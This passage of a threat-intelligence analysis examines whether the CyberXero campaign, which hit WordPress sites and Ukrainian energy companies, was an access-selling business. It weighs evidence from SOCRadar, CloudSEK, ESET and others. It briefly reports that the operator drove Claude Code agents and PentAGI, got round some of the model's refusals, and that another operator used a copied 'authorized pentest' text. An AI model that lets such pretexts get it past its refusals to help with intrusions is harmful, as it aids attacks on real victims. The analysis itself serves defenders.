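Mandiant measures the time from the first intruder's arrival to the handover to a second group, and the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It dates the handover from the earliest trace of the second group, which may be only the automatic installation of its malware. The group might not use that malware until much later, so the figure doesn't measure how long a victim has before ransomware strikes. In many of these cases the first intruder was installing the malware on the second group's behalf, so there was no wait for a buyer.

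The sample also includes only break-ins that somebody investigated. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary for Google's cloud business (Kutscher, 2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, so it probably includes few cases where access was never sold. In 30% of the ransomware cases, twice the share in 2024, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise by another intruder.

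For a forum sale, a delay of a few weeks is a better guess. Cactus arrived about three weeks after ToyMaker went quiet, and was preparing to encrypt the victim's machines 12 days later. Chainalysis found that payments to brokers across the whole market surged roughly 30 days before ransom payments and leaks of victims' data increased, according to BeInCrypto. It cautions that brokers also buy access from one another and that some buyers have no interest in ransomware. So the evidence for a delay of about a month is one well-documented case and one correlation. Talos says brokers try to sell quickly, but the delay varies a lot because the buyer decides when to start.

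### Neighbouring trades

The broker's most familiar customer is the ransomware affiliate, who uses the access to steal or encrypt data and then demands payment. Affiliates often rent their software from another group. RansomHub, one such group until it abruptly closed in April 2025, asked affiliates for a $5,000 deposit and let them keep 90% of any ransom. A broker who sells access for a fixed price gets paid even if the victim refuses to pay. Under a profit share, the broker's income depends on the extortion, but the affiliate still carries it out.

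Someone who steals a database can sell copies to many customers, and the victim can't make those copies useless by repairing the server. Access is harder to sell twice, because two buyers in one network may interfere with each other or alert the victim. Stolen data and access also sell at quite different prices. SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* (2026) puts personal records such as phone numbers and addresses at around $1 to $4 each. Those are retail prices, so multiplying them by the number of records in a large database would greatly overstate what a bulk buyer would pay.

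Payment-card thieves often break into online shops and add code that copies card numbers as customers type them at checkout. Stolen cards start at roughly $5 each in SOCRadar's index. The thief may need the same long-lasting access as a broker, but has a reason to keep it rather than sell it, since every new customer means another card to steal.

Sellers of stolen passwords are the sellers most similar to brokers. Many get the passwords from infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords saved in browsers, and sell them in bulk without checking what each one opens. A broker has normally tried the login and can tell buyers what access rights it gives. The two groups overlap, because Mandiant includes people who only sell credentials among its access providers, and Chainalysis has warned that infostealer collections now include accounts at many large companies. Somebody who buys such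 a collection, tests the passwords and resells the ones that work would meet the definition of a broker, because logging in to test them is already unauthorised entry.

### Gamaredon and Turla

In 2025 the Slovak security company ESET found two Russian hacking groups, Gamaredon and Turla, sharing access to computers in Ukraine. Gamaredon has been active since at least 2013 and attacks many Ukrainian institutions with little effort to avoid detection. Turla is more selective and mainly spies on governments and diplomats.

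In February, ESET detected both Gamaredon and Turla on four Ukrainian machines. On one of them, Gamaredon had planted a downloader on 20 January, and Turla had installed its own spying program, Kazuar, on 11 February. On 27 February the downloader fetched another Gamaredon tool, and 17 seconds later that tool fetched a command that started Kazuar again. In April and June, Gamaredon's tools installed a version of Kazuar themselves.

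ESET thought it very likely that Gamaredon had deliberately given Turla access. Both groups belong to the FSB, Russia's main domestic security agency, but to different centres within it. ESET also considered two other explanations. Turla might have hijacked Gamaredon's servers, as it had previously done with those of Iranian and Pakistani groups. ESET couldn't rule this out, because the downloader contained a token that anyone could use to change the instructions, but Turla would have had to reproduce Gamaredon's entire chain of tools. Gamaredon might instead have had its own copy of Kazuar, though ESET doubted that such a noisy group would use it on so few machines.

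Under that explanation, Gamaredon broke in, maintained the access and handed it over, but it still wasn't acting as a broker. ESET mentions no payment, and two parts of the same agency would have little need for one. Talos uses a broader term, "initial access group", which also covers state hackers who break in for others. Its example is ShroudedSnooper, an Iranian group that regularly passes access to other Iranian groups.

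Even the broader term fits Gamaredon rather badly, because sharing access looks like a sideline for a group that mostly does its own spying. ESET had detected Turla on only seven Ukrainian machines in 18 months, while Gamaredon was compromising hundreds if not thousands. The Turla case wasn't unique, since ESET had also found Gamaredon giving access to a third group, InvisiMole, in 2020.

Turla's program arrived on the February machine 22 days after Gamaredon's, about as long as the lull between ToyMaker and Cactus. An investigator who had only the two arrival times couldn't tell a criminal sale from a favour between colleagues.

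### Selling both access and data

Some intruders sell both access and stolen data. In 2022, a Chinese hacktivist group called Teng Snake was reportedly offering personal information and access to South Korea's health department on an underground forum, according to Cisco Talos.

An intruder who sells access is a broker, whatever else they sell, but "broker" may not be the best description of their business. Talos's test is whether the intruder's main aim is to hand the access over. Someone who copies a database while waiting for a buyer would pass, but someone who spends weeks extracting records and then sells the login for whatever it will fetch is better described as a data thief who also sells access.

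Selling data can also interfere with selling access. Copying a large database or posting a sample to attract buyers can alert the victim to the break-in. A ransomware group that plans to threaten a leak would presumably pay less for access if the data were already for sale. Talos says financially motivated brokers usually take passwords quickly and spend little time looking for important documents, as ToyMaker's behaviour illustrates.

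A government customer would be different, because a spy agency may want the data as much as the access. Cisco Talos thinks some criminals have likely collected information during attacks that they could sell to spies for extra income. In a talk for AVAR, an association of antivirus researchers, its researchers also described intruders who resell their most valuable victims to governments and the rest on the black market. Data theft therefore doesn't rule out an access business, but it does call for some explanation of who the customers are.

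### A WordPress site and a company network

CyberXero reached the administration panels of 429 WordPress sites, according to The Hacker News. An intruder with this access can change pages, add plugins and often run code on the web server. But a small company's site usually sits on a hosting firm's machine, with no direct connection to the company's office computers, payroll or backups. The owner can often recover from an attack by restoring a copy of the site, so a ransomware group has little reason to pay much for access. Access would be worth more if the site ran inside the company's own network, held customer records or shared a password with more important systems.

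A hacked website is mainly useful for its visitors and its harmless reputation. Mandiant describes how a group called UNC5518 added fake browser-update notices to vulnerable websites and later switched to pop-ups with instructions to run a command that installed malware. Mandiant has evidence that other criminals paid the group to distribute their tools. Turla uses hacked WordPress sites, apparently including a pizzeria's, to relay commands to Kazuar. By Talos's definition, a site used as a relay is infrastructure, so selling it for that purpose wouldn't count as selling initial access to a victim.

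A hacked website can still be the start of a ransomware attack on somebody else. In a case Mandiant investigated in 2025, a user's computer was infected with a malicious downloader when they visited such a site. About 70 minutes later, the people behind the downloader passed access to a ransomware group, which began working in the network 45 minutes after that. The group stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. The valuable access was to the visitor's network, which the attackers reached through the website.

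Sellers on the forums also offer access to websites. Rapid7 found that "admin panel" was the most common type of access offered for government organisations, mostly on DarkForums. That category could include systems holding citizens' records, so its prices are a poor guide to what access to a small shop's website is worth, and Rapid7 gives no separate price for WordPress sites. Access to those sites probably sells cheaply and in bulk, because automated attacks can compromise hundreds of them and a criminal distributing malware needs many. An intruder could also make money from a site's visitors or checkout pages without selling access.

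## The two campaign tracks

SOCRadar describes two campaigns that CyberXero ran at the same time, one against small websites and the other against the systems of large companies. In the automated track, software searched worldwide for vulnerable WordPress sites and online shops and broke into them. In the manual track, the operator individually targeted Ukrainian energy companies and utilities.

### Known flaws in WordPress

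WordPress is free software for building and running websites, and a large share of the world's sites use it. Those sites run much of the same code, so an attacker with a working exploit can try it on any site whose owner hasn't installed the fix. According to The Hacker News, the automated track relied on flaws that were already known.

Two of the flaws make up wp2shell. Attackers chain them, using one after the other, to get remote code execution, the ability to run their own commands on someone else's server over the internet. Underhill (2026), in *WordPress Remote Code Execution Flaws Get Public Exploits*, reported on 20 July that sample programs demonstrating the attack were public. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*, reported that the flaws were under mass attack and that millions of sites might be exposed, although a patch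 existed. AI had helped both to find the flaw and to develop an attack that used it.

By late July, anyone using wp2shell was racing against site owners installing the patch and against many other attackers. CyberXero's victims are therefore harder to recognise, because a web shell from that period could be another attacker's. Some of the sites CyberXero entered may also have had other intruders already.

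The third flaw, in the Support Board chat plugin, is an SQL injection flaw, named after the language programs use to query databases. A WordPress site's database holds its pages, user accounts and scrambled passwords, and a chat plugin may add customers' conversations. The flaw therefore gives an attacker access to data first, and the attacker may need another step to take control of the site.

WordPress normally installs its own minor security updates automatically, but site owners have to update most plugins themselves or switch on automatic updates for them. That could explain why CyberXero targeted Support Board even though wp2shell was available, but the operator may simply have added every exploit it found.

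The Hacker News writes that the automated track was designed to get access and payment data. The published results cover only access and include no count of stolen cards. None of the three flaws is specific to shop software, though they would open some of the many online shops that run on WordPress. Small shops usually leave card payments to a specialist company and don't store full card numbers, so an intruder would normally have to capture the numbers at checkout. None of the press accounts describes CyberXero doing this. The operator may only have hoped to get payment data, or SOCRadar may have found evidence of theft that the press left out.

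### One run against 4,708 targets

The only detailed figures for the automated track come from a single run. The software scanned 4,708 targets, confirmed access to 429 WordPress administration panels (about 9% of the targets) and then planted 32 web shells (about one for every 147 targets) in 61 seconds.

It's unclear whether a target was a website, a single web address or a machine hosting dozens of sites. We also don't know how the operator compiled the list. A 9% success rate would be alarmingly high for a random selection of websites, many of which didn't use WordPress at all, but much less impressive if the scanner had already narrowed the list to sites that looked vulnerable. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of the world's WordPress sites are vulnerable.

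Some of the 429 panels may also be of little value. By default, even a WordPress subscriber, the lowest account role, can open a small part of the panel to edit their own profile, but installing plugins normally requires an administrator account. If SOCRadar counted every successful login, the operator may not have been able to take over all 429 sites.

It is also unclear how the software got into the panels. It may have exploited the flaws or tried passwords that the operator had guessed, stolen or bought. If it used passwords, some of the "access" in this run might have come from an earlier break-in, possibly by somebody else.

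The 32 web shells may have been on fewer than 32 sites, because attackers sometimes put several on one site in case the owner finds one. Some may not have worked, since a server can refuse to run an unfamiliar file and a security plugin can delete it. But the count leaves out sites where the operator had an administrator's login and planted nothing. Someone with that login can add a web shell later, so the operator probably had access to more than 32 sites.

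The software planted a web shell roughly every two seconds, which is too fast for a person working by hand. An ordinary script can send the same file to a list of sites just as quickly, so the speed isn't evidence that AI was making decisions. The 61 seconds exclude the scanning and the work of getting into the panels, which could have taken minutes or days.

At that speed, the software could have put a web shell on all 429 sites in under 14 minutes, so it probably didn't stop at 32 for lack of time. Most of the accounts may have lacked the necessary rights, or the sites may have blocked the file. The operator may also have chosen a small batch to test the method.

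One run doesn't show how large the whole campaign was. The operator may have run the software many times, but multiplying these results by the number of runs would count some sites more than once if the lists overlapped. SOCRadar also considered the campaign ongoing in October, so any total would have been provisional.

Дунаев writes that SOCRadar's report mentions more than 40 organisations worldwide, which is far fewer than 429. Perhaps SOCRadar listed only the organisations it could identify, or only those where it had evidence of more than a successful login. The 32 web shells, the four Ukrainian organisations that lost data and the seven that the operator only scouted add up to 43. That would fit "more than 40" if every web shell was on a different organisation's site, but it could easily be a coincidence.

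The confirmed compromises in Poland, China and the Netherlands presumably belong to the automated track, since SOCRadar describes the manual track's targets as Ukrainian. The Hacker News gives no numbers for these compromises and doesn't describe the victims. If SOCRadar assigned countries by server location, some victims may be based elsewhere. The Netherlands, for example, has many data centres that host websites for foreign companies.

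### Ukrainian energy companies and utilities

The automated track targeted vulnerable websites regardless of who owned them. In the manual track, the operator chose particular organisations first and then looked for a way into each one. The Hacker News describes this track as deep reconnaissance followed by manual exploitation.

This kind of reconnaissance usually involves finding out which of a company's systems face the internet, what software they run and who works there. Much of this information is public, and the company may never notice someone collecting it. The work is hard to automate fully because large companies set up their systems differently, so an approach that works on one may fail on another. They also tend to fix well-known flaws sooner than small website owners do.

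According to Дунаев, the seven companies that the operator scouted without a confirmed break-in included the national grid operator and the country's largest private energy group. SOCRadar doesn't name either company. Some Ukrainian news outlets have identified them as Ukrenergo and DTEK, but neither had confirmed this when Дунаев wrote. This evidence doesn't show that either company was hacked.

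The operator stole data from a district heating company in Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. The company pipes hot water from central plants to blocks of flats. The press accounts don't explain how the operator got in. The stolen data included login records, so the operator may have got in through a website where customers check their bills, but an intruder already inside the company's network could have copied the same records.

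The stolen data that Дунаев lists all concerns customers and their accounts. Paganini (2026), in *CyberXero Used 51 AI Agents to Steal 628,000 Ukrainian Records*, describes the haul as including "sensitive data from energy infrastructure", which could be taken to mean plans of the heating network or passwords for its equipment. Companies often keep billing systems separate from the systems that control boilers and pumps, and there is no public evidence that CyberXero reached those controls or interrupted anyone's heating.

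### The 628,000 records

CyberXero took more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. According to Дунаев, 564,073 of these, about 90%, were the heating company's subscriber records.

| Data | Number of records |
|---|---|
| Heating company's subscribers | 564,073 |
| Three other organisations (by subtraction) | About 64,000 |
| Reported total | More than 628,000 |
| Heating company's login entries (apparently not in the total) | 213,340 |

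The subscriber figure is plausible for Kharkiv, which had about 1.4 million residents before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. With two or three people in each home, that would be about 470,000 to 700,000 households, so the stolen file could cover most of the city. It might also include old accounts of people who have since moved away. However, SOCRadar is the only source for the figure, which news outlets repeat in rounded form, and the company hasn't confirmed it.

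The heating company's subscriber records and login entries add up to 777,413, well above the total reported for all four organisations. That total can't include all of the login entries, and probably includes none. If it includes none, the operator copied at least 841,000 records and login entries. The reported total is more useful for judging the harm, because somebody who logs in every month creates a new entry each time without exposing another person.

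Even the lower number isn't a count of people, although the title of Дунаев's article refers to 628,000 Ukrainians. A heating account normally belongs to a household, so one record can reveal a whole family's address. There may also be duplicates, since somebody who owns two flats could have two accounts, and one person could appear in several organisations' databases.

Each subscriber record contains personal data, a home address and an account number. Dunaev warns that fraudsters often use databases like this when they phone people and pretend to work for the heating or gas company. A caller who knows the subscriber's address and account number sounds more convincing when asking about an unpaid bill. Dunaev advises subscribers to hang up and call the number on an official bill.

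SOCRadar also warned that the combination of names and home addresses puts particular people at risk, as well as their money. Kharkiv is about 30 kilometres from the Russian border and under frequent attack. Anyone looking for an army officer or a local official there could search the file for that person's address. The login entries add dates and IP addresses, which often give a rough location, so they might show that a subscriber had started logging in from another city or from abroad. The press accounts don't make clear whether SOCRadar's description refers to logins by the company's staff. If it does, the entries would be much less useful for this.

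The manual track produced about 90% of the records, since these came from the heating provider, which The Hacker News names as one of that track's targets. It's less clear which track produced the other 64,000. The Hacker News mentions the four organisations straight after the WordPress flaws, as victims of "the campaign", which could refer to either track or to both. The other three organisations could be utilities that the operator chose by hand, or organisations whose websites turned up in a scan.

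This also affects the manual track's apparent success rate. If all four organisations belonged to that track, the operator stole data from four of its 11 known targets. If only the heating provider did, the operator stole data from one of eight. Neither figure is reliable, because the operator may have given up on other companies without leaving a trace, or may still have been working on some of the seven other known targets.

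### What the two tracks share

SOCRadar places both tracks on its map of eight linked machines, and the servers that hold the attack files could have supported either one. Cobalt Strike probably mattered more to the manual track, because intruders mostly use it to control ordinary computers inside a company's network. It would be little use on a small WordPress site at a hosting firm.

The operator used two AI set-ups for partly different jobs. Claude Code's 51 agents covered reconnaissance, scanning, combining exploits and the work after a break-in. The operator used PentAGI to carry out attacks and to generate payloads, the programs that run on a victim's machine. PentAGI was connected to Cobalt Strike through an AI provider's online service. The Hacker News doesn't name that provider, so the model behind PentAGI may not have been Claude. The number of agents shows how finely the operator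 divided the work, but not how much of it AI did or how well. The operator also got round some of the model's refusals.

"Manual" probably means that a person chose the companies, read what the software found and decided what to try next. The operator probably still used AI, because the manual track was mainly reconnaissance, which was one of the agents' jobs. Paganini's title, in which 51 agents steal 628,000 records, suggests a more automated theft than SOCRadar describes. The agents may have helped with the break-in at the heating provider, but the public evidence doesn't show which steps they carried out.

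The tracks differ more clearly in how much effort the operator put into each target. In the automated track, a failed attempt wasted almost no effort, and the software could move on to the next of several thousand targets. The manual track had perhaps a dozen targets and each took real work, so the operator must have had some reason to choose those companies in particular.

The two tracks may also have overlapped. For example, a worldwide scan could have found a vulnerable website belonging to a Ukrainian utility, and the operator could have continued the attack by hand. No such case appears in the press accounts. SOCRadar could check for overlap by looking for Ukrainian victims that appear first in the scan results and later in the session logs.

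## Whether the evidence shows an access-selling business

The two campaigns show how CyberXero got into systems, but a thief or a spy could also have run them. The broker label is correct only if CyberXero gained access in quantity, kept it usable, passed it to others, and did so for money, even if SOCRadar reached the label by different reasoning.

Passing the access on to others is the most important sign of an access-selling business, because an active thief who sells nothing also does everything else on the list. It also has the least public evidence, and none of the press accounts describes a sale.

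### Gaining access in quantity

In a single run, the operator's software got into 429 WordPress administration panels, which is plenty for a broker to sell, judging by quantity alone. The operator also kept a separate machine for finding targets, which suggests that scanning was routine.

However, most of this access isn't what ransomware affiliates want to buy, because a small firm's website rarely leads into a company's internal network. It's unclear whether CyberXero had much access that did. The operator took data from four Ukrainian organisations, but an attacker can copy a database through an SQL injection flaw without having an account on the victim's network. If the operator got the records that way, there may have been little access left to sell once the owner fixed a single web page.

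Some criminals do sell access to websites. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) summarises Rapid7's research on online shops that supply fraudsters. One of them, Xleet, advertises web shells, servers for sending email, and logins to cPanel, a control panel that many hosting companies give customers to manage their sites. Fraudsters are more likely to get past spam filters if they send mail through somebody else's server. A hacked WordPress site could often supply at least one of these products, so CyberXero had a lot to sell through a shop like Xleet, but perhaps very little that a ransomware group would buy.

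A high number of break-ins doesn't by itself show that an attacker sells access, because mass break-ins are also common among attackers who mainly want data. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who scanned millions of targets for a flaw called React2Shell and used Claude Code to help run the work. The software scored each successful break-in, alerted the operator and collected passwords and keys from the victim. That operation had more than twice as many confirmed break-ins as CyberXero's one documented run.

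### Keeping the access usable

The 32 web shells are the best evidence that CyberXero meant to come back. Cobalt Strike also suggests this, because the program it installs on a hacked computer regularly contacts the attacker's server for new instructions. But The Hacker News doesn't mention any victim whose computers were running Cobalt Strike.

At most 7% of the 429 sites had web shells. The operator could enter the rest only by the original route, which the owner could close at any time. A broker could still sell such access quickly, or plant web shells only after a customer had paid. The low share doesn't count heavily against the broker label, though it suggests the operator wasn't carefully preparing every site for sale.

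Attackers also keep access for themselves. Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP) has seen attackers return to systems they had already hacked. It thinks they may have been checking whether the access still worked, the owner had fixed the flaw and the stolen passwords were still valid. A broker would have reason to make the same checks before a sale. But SSSCIP sees a wider pattern of attackers using old access to prepare the next stage of their own operations, so continued access isn't good evidence of a plan to sell.

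An inventory of compromised systems would be better evidence that access is being sold. The Russian-speaking broker that CloudSEK profiled kept separate target lists for at least 13 countries or regions. The broker sorted scanned machines into vulnerable, not vulnerable and unreachable, and kept the "not vulnerable" list to try again later. One scanner broke into load balancers (devices that spread incoming traffic across several servers), created administrator logins on them and saved its successes in a file called good.log for the broker to review.

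CyberXero must have kept some record of successful logins, or SOCRadar couldn't have counted 429 of them. A thief who didn't sell access would need a record like that too, so whether it points to selling depends on its contents. A web address and password would be useful to anyone, but the victim's annual revenue, industry and level of access rights would mainly help someone writing an advertisement or setting a price. The Hacker News lists reconnaissance output among the files but doesn't say whether that output included these details.

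The DFIR Report found that the React2Shell operator sorted the access and checked that the stolen data was genuine. Even careful sorting would therefore not show whether CyberXero was preparing access for sale or deciding which victims to steal from first.

### Passing it to others

The press accounts describe no advertisement, buyer, price or later attack by somebody else, any of which could show that CyberXero passed access on.

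An analyst looking for an advertisement would have to match it to the victim by description, since it is unlikely to include SOCRadar's codename or the victim's name. That might be feasible for the heating company, because few Ukrainian utilities have more than half a million subscribers, but it would be nearly impossible for one small online shop among thousands unless the seller gave more detail. According to IntelFusions, Xleet often does this by posting screenshots or a test email sent from a hacked account to its own address.

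SOCRadar was unusually well placed to find a matching advertisement because it had the operator's files and monitors criminal markets. Such an advertisement would have been the best evidence for the broker label, so the press would probably have mentioned it if SOCRadar had published one. The lack of any mention is a reason for some doubt about the label, but not a strong one. IntelFusions reports that after takedowns of large criminal marketplaces, much of the trade moved to small shops, Telegram channels and direct deals, where outsiders see less of it.

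The folder could also contain traces of buyers, although none of the six kinds of files that The Hacker News lists is customer correspondence or a record of payments. The AI session logs might still help, because someone who gives an AI agent most of the technical work may also ask it to look up a victim's revenue, translate a customer's message or write an advertisement. Any of these requests would be much better evidence of brokerage than another break-in.

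A later attack on the same victim by a different criminal would make a sale more likely, though it wouldn't prove one. There was enough time for such an attack, since SOCRadar traces the activity back to July and published in October, and ransomware seems to follow a sale by roughly a month. No account describes a second attacker at any of CyberXero's victims.

That silence is weak evidence about the websites, because someone who bought a hacked site to send spam or infect its visitors would have no reason to announce it, and the owner might never notice. A ransomware attack on one of the Ukrainian organisations would be harder to miss, but the public evidence covers only four that lost data, and some ransomware groups say they avoid critical infrastructure. SOCRadar's report may also have prompted victims to close the security holes before a buyer could use them.

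CyberXero is less likely to have been a ransomware affiliate because The Hacker News mentions no encryptors, the programs that lock a victim's files, in its folder. SOCRadar evidently reports encryptors when it finds them. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reported that SOCRadar had found 46 encryptor builds, along with AI chats and stolen credentials, on seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. But data thieves and spies don't need encryptors either, so the lack of any mention does little to show that CyberXero was a broker.

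### What the "monetization infrastructure" does

SOCRadar labels one of the eight machines on its map "monetization infrastructure". The Hacker News doesn't explain what that machine does, and the label alone isn't evidence that anyone bought access.

The machine's function could decide whether CyberXero sold access. A shop on it with logins for sale, or a program that gave customers a working password after payment, would be direct evidence of brokerage. If the machine collected card numbers from hacked checkout pages, CyberXero would look more like a card thief. Criminals also use servers to make money by redirecting a hacked site's visitors to scams or by sending spam. In those cases the operator would be using the access personally, or renting out the results without giving customers the access itself.

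A traditional broker has little need for a dedicated server, since a forum and a chat program are enough for a few sales a month. A server makes more sense for a business with many small transactions, such as sales of stolen cards or cheap website logins. This server is therefore slight evidence that CyberXero made money from hacked websites in bulk, and it provides very little evidence about the Ukrainian utilities.

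SOCRadar presumably had a reason for the label, such as a program it found on the machine or a token in one of the operator's scripts. Readers would learn more about CyberXero's business from a short description of either than from the number of AI agents.

### The profit motive

SOCRadar calls CyberXero financially motivated, which is fairly convincing for the automated track. One of that track's two aims is payment data, which is mainly useful for fraud. Small online shops in several countries would also be odd targets for espionage. But a profit motive doesn't show that the operator sold access, because they could also make money by stealing cards, blackmailing a victim or selling a database.

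Attacks like these can be cheap enough to make even low-value websites worth hacking. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) ("Hacker used AI agents to steal data from more than 600,000 bank cards") reports on a criminal whose exposed servers Gambit Security found. Gambit estimated that the AI tools cost between $3.13 and $79.31 for each company attacked. The estimate may not include servers or the attacker's time. Still, at those costs a criminal could profit from selling access for $100 if enough attacks succeed.

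The Ukrainian work is harder to explain as a way to make money because it took more effort and the data known to have been taken is mostly about households. An unrelated case gives a very rough idea of what such data might be worth. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine grocery chain ATB confirms cyberattack as hackers threaten to leak data*, reported that the group DataSuckers had demanded $400,000 from ATB. The group claimed to have data on 7.9 million customers, which works out to about five cents each. At that rate, CyberXero's 628,000 records would come to about $32,000.

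That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It comes from a ransom demand, not a completed sale, and ATB denied that any customer data had been compromised. DataSuckers later said it would sell the database "for a substantial amount", without naming a price. But $32,000 would be decent pay for a few weeks of work by one person, so the operator would have had a financial reason to rob a heating company even without a government customer. By contrast, no money is known to have come from the scouting of seven other energy companies and utilities.

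The press accounts don't mention any demand that CyberXero's victims pay. A broker would have no reason to demand payment, but neither would someone who planned to sell the records or was collecting them for a client.

### CloudSEK's broker and the ransomware claims

CloudSEK had better evidence that its Russian-speaking broker passed access on. The operator's files covered scanning, breaking in, stealing passwords and moving through the victim's network, but not encryption, extortion or a site for leaking data. CloudSEK writes that the operator took access "to the point where it becomes sellable" and then left it.

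The operator stole administrator passwords from one victim, the American healthcare provider Greater Pittsburgh Orthopaedic Associates, and took a backup key from its central server. Windows uses that key to recover the secrets it stores for users across the network, so a thief can use it to unlock saved passwords on many computers. The ransomware group RansomHouse later listed the practice on its leak site and claimed to have encrypted the practice's data.

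The other named victim is Martec Marine, the Italian ship-safety supplier. The operator forged a ten-year login ticket on its network in January 2026, and a different group, Tengu, claimed the company as a victim the following month. The forged ticket would have been a good product to sell because it would keep working even if employees changed their passwords.

CloudSEK says it found several more victims that a ransomware group claimed within weeks of the operator gaining access. It cites the short interval and the variety of ransomware groups as reasons to think the operator passed the access on.

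The interval is suggestive, but another intruder might have found the same victims independently, because most of the operator's exploits were public and the vulnerable devices faced the internet. Suppose the operator broke into 200 organisations, and each had a 1% chance that an unrelated ransomware group would attack it during the following month. About two of them would then appear on leak sites by coincidence. A 1% monthly risk is probably too high even for badly protected companies, but CloudSEK doesn't publish how many victims it checked or how many matches it found, so readers can't tell how far the matches exceed what chance would produce.

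The variety of groups is less persuasive. A broker with several customers would produce it, but so would a single affiliate who works with several ransomware groups, and CloudSEK's own explanation mentions such an affiliate. The absence of an encryptor on the exposed server also doesn't fully rule out an affiliate, who could have carried out the extortion from a different server.

CloudSEK also gets a date wrong in an argument that depends on timing. It says the operator's files run into "late 2026", but 24 Канал's *Російські хакери продають доступ до мереж, що шпигують за оборонним сектором України* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about the findings, appeared on 4 August. The error doesn't affect the order of events at Martec Marine, where both dates fall early in the year.

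Even this case includes no advertisement, buyer or payment; CloudSEK inferred the handover from what happened to the victims. 24 Канал says the group earns millions from selling access, but CloudSEK's report gives no income figure.

The inference still seems reasonable for CloudSEK's broker, who had deep access to company networks and apparently did nothing to extort the owners, several of whom then appeared on ransomware sites. CyberXero's public record shows only the access, and mostly to websites. CloudSEK's broker broke into firewalls, remote-access devices and other equipment that often connects directly to a company's internal network. That kind of access is much closer to what ransomware groups buy than a WordPress login is.

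### The same broker's work against Ukraine

The operator CloudSEK describes also spent time on targets with no obvious value to a ransomware group. The operator catalogued thousands of Ukrainian domains belonging to government, education, media and commercial organisations. Defence manufacturers, energy producers, telecommunications companies and broadcasters appeared in the lists and results. The operator stole source code and saved hundreds of images from internet-connected cameras and hundreds of screenshots from exposed remote desktops.

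The cameras are the best reason to suspect a government customer, because an ordinary criminal seems unlikely to pay for hundreds of pictures of Ukrainian industrial sites. In July 2026, the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD warned that Russian state actors were breaking into such cameras across Ukraine, the EU and NATO countries and using image recognition to find military vehicles and cargo. In Ukraine, the pictures helped them locate and target soldiers and equipment.

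CloudSEK has moderate-to-high confidence that this work was state-nexus, but how a government was involved remains unclear. In its summary, CloudSEK favours a contractor selling to state buyers. In its more cautious final assessment, it says the files can't show whether a government directed the operator, hired them or just bought the results. The cautious version seems right, because the folder would probably contain similar images in all three cases.

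The data CyberXero is known to have taken is less revealing. Household records from a heating company are useful to fraudsters as well as spies, and none of the press accounts mentions camera images, source code or military equipment. Both cases involve energy targets, but CloudSEK could point to a specific collection method that intelligence services had linked to Russia, and the public evidence on CyberXero includes nothing similar.

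No source says CyberXero and CloudSEK's operator are the same actor. Both spoke Russian, left a folder open, attacked Ukrainian organisations and experimented with AI agents, but a growing number of criminals fit that description. CloudSEK's operator used Sliver to control hacked machines and mainly attacked network equipment, while CyberXero used Cobalt Strike and attacked WordPress. These differences don't prove they are different people, since anyone can change tools, but they do mean that CloudSEK's evidence of resale can't make up for the lack of such evidence about CyberXero.

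### Three readings of the two tracks

An operator who runs both a mass campaign and a targeted one isn't necessarily an access broker. CloudSEK found that the Chinese-speaking operator who used a copied "authorized pentest" text did both, exploiting vulnerable systems across the internet and separately targeting cryptocurrency organisations. CloudSEK describes the targeted campaign as theft. At least three explanations are plausible for CyberXero.

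CyberXero may have been a broker that sold cheap website logins in bulk and more expensive access to company networks one at a time. This would explain why the operator automated the work on logins but handled company networks by hand, because a cheap login isn't worth an hour of manual work, while access to a large company might be. This reading also fits the web shells and the apparent lack of ransomware.

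Selling access doesn't explain the Ukrainian thefts very well. Copying more than half a million subscriber records could alert the heating company and spoil the access before a sale. Ukrainian utilities are also an odd choice for a broker seeking high prices. A heating company in a city under regular attack is unlikely to pay a large ransom, and some ransomware groups wouldn't want the access anyway. A broker who could choose high-priced targets anywhere would probably prefer an American manufacturer.

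The operator might have chosen Ukraine for practical reasons. A Russian speaker can read much of what is on a Ukrainian company's systems, and an attacker in Russia would have little fear of the local police. These reasons would explain an interest in Ukrainian companies in general, but not the concentration on energy.

The operator may be a thief who also sells access, taking whatever will sell, whether card numbers, personal records or a login. This would explain the interest in payment data, the copied databases and the "monetization infrastructure". Access could be a by-product that the operator sells after taking the data.

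The main weakness is that nobody has reported any stolen cards. In the Gambit case, investigators found card-stealing code on 19 websites and more than 600,000 card records, according to InternetUA. At least 27 companies were compromised in six days in September. If CyberXero was running a similar business from July, SOCRadar should have found some similar evidence, and the press would have had good reason to mention it. CyberXero may have tried to steal cards without much success, or kept the stolen card data on another machine.

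This reading also doesn't explain all of the scouting. A large private energy group may have millions of household customers whose data is worth stealing, but a national grid operator mostly deals with other companies, so it would be a poor place to look for personal records. CyberXero might have gone through a list of well-known energy companies without giving much thought to what data each one held.

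**The operator may be a criminal with a state customer.** The worldwide campaign would then be ordinary crime, and the Ukrainian work would be for a government that wants access or information. This best explains why the operator chose energy companies, spent time on them and included the grid operator. Russia has an obvious interest in Ukraine's energy system, and home addresses in Kharkiv could also be useful to its intelligence services. The broker CloudSEK described shows that a similar mix of work is plausible.

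However, it requires a customer, and there is no direct evidence of one. It also doesn't predict that the operator would start with household billing data, when network plans or equipment passwords would be more useful for sabotage. The operator may have taken what was easy to reach, but an ordinary criminal would do that too.

The readings make different predictions about what SOCRadar or another investigator should find:

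| Reading | Use of the monetization server | Operator's files | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker with cheap and expensive access | Selling logins or taking payment for them | Working logins with notes on revenue and access rights | Other criminals attack the same victims with different tools |
| Thief who also sells access | Collecting card numbers or selling records | Card-stealing code, card numbers and databases prepared for sale | The heating company's records appear on a criminal market |
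| Criminal with a state customer | Ordinary criminal income only | Requests for particular companies, staff details and network plans | Intruders quietly return to the energy companies, with no public sale |

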